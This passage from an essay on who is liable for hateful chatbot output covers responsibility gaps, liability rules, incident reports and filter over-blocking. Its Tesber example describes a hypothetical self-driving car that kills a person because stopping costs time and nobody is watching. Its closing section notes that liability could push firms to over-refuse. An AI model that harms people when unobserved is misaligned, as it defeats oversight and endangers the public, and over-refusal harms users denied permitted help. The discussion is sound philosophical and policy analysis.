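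If developers that let anyone download their models for free were fully liable for every copy, they might stop releasing them, even to users who would have run them responsibly. These developers earn nothing from each copy and may never learn who is running it. They therefore can't include the expected cost of lawsuits in a price or refuse careless customers, as a developer that rents out its model can.

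*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a narrower rule, under which whoever controls the part of the system that failed is liable for the failure. A developer would be liable for the data it chose and the tests it skipped before releasing a free model, but not for a safeguard that a retailer later removed. Tying liability to control is attractive, but hateful output often requires several failures at once, such as a poor choice of data and a missing filter, so courts would still have to divide some losses.

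A cap on damages would also limit the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict but limited liability for AI developers, though only for a narrow group of catastrophic accidents. For smaller harms, a cap set too low would bring back the original problem. With a cap of 500,000, the company would again save money by not spending 600,000 on prevention.

### Whether anyone is responsible at all

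The arguments so far depend on the assumption that somebody could fairly be held responsible for the chatbot's output. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in 2004, when he described the responsibility gap. In an example that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, a lift learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and it makes no sense to blame the lift.

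Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, reviews replies to the claim that AI creates a responsibility gap. Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, and others would divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and responsibility for the future. Different gaps call for different remedies. For example, a rule that makes a careful retailer pay for a slur it couldn't have foreseen from its chatbot compensates the victim without showing that anyone was culpable. A duty to retest the chatbot addresses responsibility for the future but doesn't provide compensation.

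Constantinescu also separates control over a process from control over its outcome. The distinction was made for digital avatars that imitate a particular person, but it is just as useful for a retailer's chatbot. The retailer can't control how the model produces its words, but it can control whether they reach a customer by running a filter or taking the chatbot offline. Constantinescu's conditions for holding people responsible for their avatars include a right to veto, and a filter gives the retailer something similar.

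Other replies place the fault in the decision to release the system. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that the user of an AI is responsible for what it causes if they knowingly ran the risk (reported in Stuart and Kneer, *Guilty Artificial Minds*, 2021). The same reasoning applies to a firm that releases a chatbot to the public. A developer can't foresee each hateful reply, but it can estimate from tests how often they will occur. If it releases the model despite a high rate of slurs, it has knowingly accepted that some people will receive them. Even Matthias allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

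A smaller gap remains, because a firm that tests thoroughly and installs a good filter may still miss a slur that no reasonable test would have found. It may be better to call that an accident, as some critics of Matthias would, and to decide separately whether the firm should pay for it.

### Promises, apologies and speech

Löhr thinks chatbots create an additional gap because they talk. When people make a statement or a promise, they owe something to the listener in particular. If someone goes to the bank on a Sunday because a friend wrongly said it was open, the friend owes them an apology or an excuse. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. This Alexa promises to buy a new product when the product comes out, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that Alexa is still learning. Löhr concludes that Amazon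 didn't break the promise and that Alexa can't owe anybody anything.

Most philosophers who write about this treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for the company or its engineers. Löhr rejects that account for advanced chatbots, because the company often can't say why the chatbot made a statement and wouldn't accept being bound by it. He argues that either chatbots don't really make promises and assertions, or people need a broader idea of responsibility that includes chatbots, and he prefers the second option.

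The disagreement matters much less for hateful output than it first appears, because Löhr accepts that the company is responsible when its chatbot says something racist or sexist, since the company can fix the problem. His argument is stronger for small everyday errors, but it still relies on Amazon's own statement that the product needs time to learn. If that is true, Amazon would have chosen to sell a product that makes promises before it can keep them. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said without treating the chatbot as a person.

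### Blaming a machine in a limited sense

A few philosophers go further and argue that some machines deserve blame. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare two taxi drivers who will do anything to maximise profit, a man called Travis and a self-driving car called Tesber. Each finds someone lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Travis is to blame because he doesn't care about killing people. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same is true of Tesber.

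They argue that not caring about something means lacking a desire for it, and that machines can have desires on several theories of desire. On one of these theories, desiring something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward, as many AI systems do. They also require that the lack of a desire explain the harmful act, which means the machine could realistically have had the desire and would then have acted differently. Tesber meets this condition because its designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people.

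That last condition makes it harder for a firm to pass the blame to its chatbot. The machine is blameworthy partly because its designers could have built it differently, which is also a good reason to blame the designers. This kind of blame is also limited. Altehenger and colleagues mean that people can fittingly judge the machine's conduct as, say, ruthless, and disapprove of it. They don't think this implies that the machine deserves punishment or has a duty to explain itself. Someone could therefore call a chatbot's reply vicious in this sense and still hold the firm liable for all the damages.

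Stuart and Kneer worry that people who blame machines will excuse the humans. In their experiment, 513 people read about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm, and blamed all three to a fairly similar degree. But participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people sense the danger of excusing the humans. They didn't test that explanation, though it would fit the mock jurors' reluctance to assign an AI a large share of the fault for an actual loss.

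### Norms that would help to assign responsibility

Liability rules based on control require evidence about what failed, and the firms hold most of that evidence. Several norms could make it public, but some would be more useful than others.

The findings best support incident reports that name the changed component. xAI's explanation of Grok's posts in July 2025 became much more informative once its staff had traced them to three lines of instructions, whereas its earlier remarks about training and users were of little help. A good report would give the time of the change, the component, the results of tests with and without it, and the safeguards that should have caught the problem. Without that last item, a firm could truthfully name one bad instruction and leave out the missing filter. A firm should also label its first explanation as provisional, since it will often be a guess. Reports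 also help with liability, because once a failure is public, other firms can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

Publishing system prompts takes little effort and lets outsiders notice suspicious instructions, but it can also mislead them. In Grok's case, some experts suspected a line in xAI's published prompt, but the company later blamed instructions that other code had added. Publication is of limited use unless it covers every instruction the model receives and records when each one changed. Retailers may object that publishing a full prompt helps people get around its safeguards, in which case they could give it to an auditor instead.

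Documentation of training data helps to identify who chose the text, and complaints about the data should go to them. It does not reliably predict what a finished chatbot will produce. Li and colleagues trained one model partly on 4chan text and another on cleaner data. A list of sources would have made the first model look worse, but it was the less toxic of the two after treatment to reduce toxicity. Developers should publish toxicity test results alongside the list of sources and repeat the tests after any further training.

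If the developer and the owner can bargain, a contract can get harm prevented even when the liable party can't prevent it. Suppose a retailer owns the chatbot and is liable for 1,000,000 of harm, which only the developer can prevent, at a cost of 600,000. The retailer can pay the developer to prevent it, and both can come out ahead. Bargaining is harder when the developer has many customers. If 1,000 retailers each expect 1,000 of harm, they would all gain if each paid 600 towards the developer's work, but each would prefer the others to pay, because the improved model will benefit even those that don't.

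Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzed a similar market mathematically, with one model provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefit to everyone else. Minimum safety standards raised investment in the AI model, but strict ones reduced profits and could make the provider leave the market. The main analysis assumes that only the firms using the AI model pay for accidents. Making the provider liable gave similar results, which suggests that shifting liability to providers may achieve less than hoped when fees can adjust.

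A contract also can't settle what the firms owe to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract divides losses between the provider and the deployer but doesn't bind the person harmed. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that naming a customer as the owner of a system shouldn't make it responsible for parts it can't control. The most useful contract terms would require the developer to share its test results and announce changes to the model, and would state which firm runs the reply filter.

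Plain product descriptions have the weakest support as a way to keep blame on the right party. In most experiments, whether a chatbot was called a thinking assistant or a tool made little difference to whom people blamed. Plain descriptions may still be useful because customers can hold a firm to a clear statement about what its filter blocks. If firms were required to describe their safeguards, they also could not avoid deception claims by promising nothing.

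### When the output is lawful

Liability for hateful but lawful replies would give firms a reason to block too much. A firm would pay for each slur that reached a customer, but when its filter blocked harmless replies, customers would lose more than the firm would.

The earlier filter example shows the imbalance. In a million replies, 100 of them hateful, Amazon's filter would stop 92 of the hateful ones and also block about 75,000 harmless ones. Suppose each hateful reply does 5,000 of harm, which the firm must pay for, and each wrongly blocked reply costs the firm 1 and its customer 10. The firm uses the filter because it saves 460,000 in liability and loses 75,000. But the blocked replies cost the firm and its customers 825,000 in total, which is more than the harm prevented. The amounts are invented, and a shop's filter should make far fewer errors, but a filter on a chatbot that discusses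 religion or history might not.

Liability for every slur a chatbot produces could do the most harm to the people it is meant to protect. A firm that feared lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing the groups that slurs target. Stranisci and colleagues found that one filter for training data flagged sentences mentioning transgender people much more often than those mentioning cisgender people.

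In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent most liability for hateful chatbot output that is otherwise lawful. Where legislators have a choice, they could reserve damages for output that is already unlawful, such as defamation or incitement, and make the firm that could have prevented it pay in full. For lawful hateful output, a duty to test chatbots and publish the results would put some pressure on firms without making them pay damages for individual replies. The published results should include how many harmless replies the filter blocks, because otherwise a firm could look safer just by refusing more questions.
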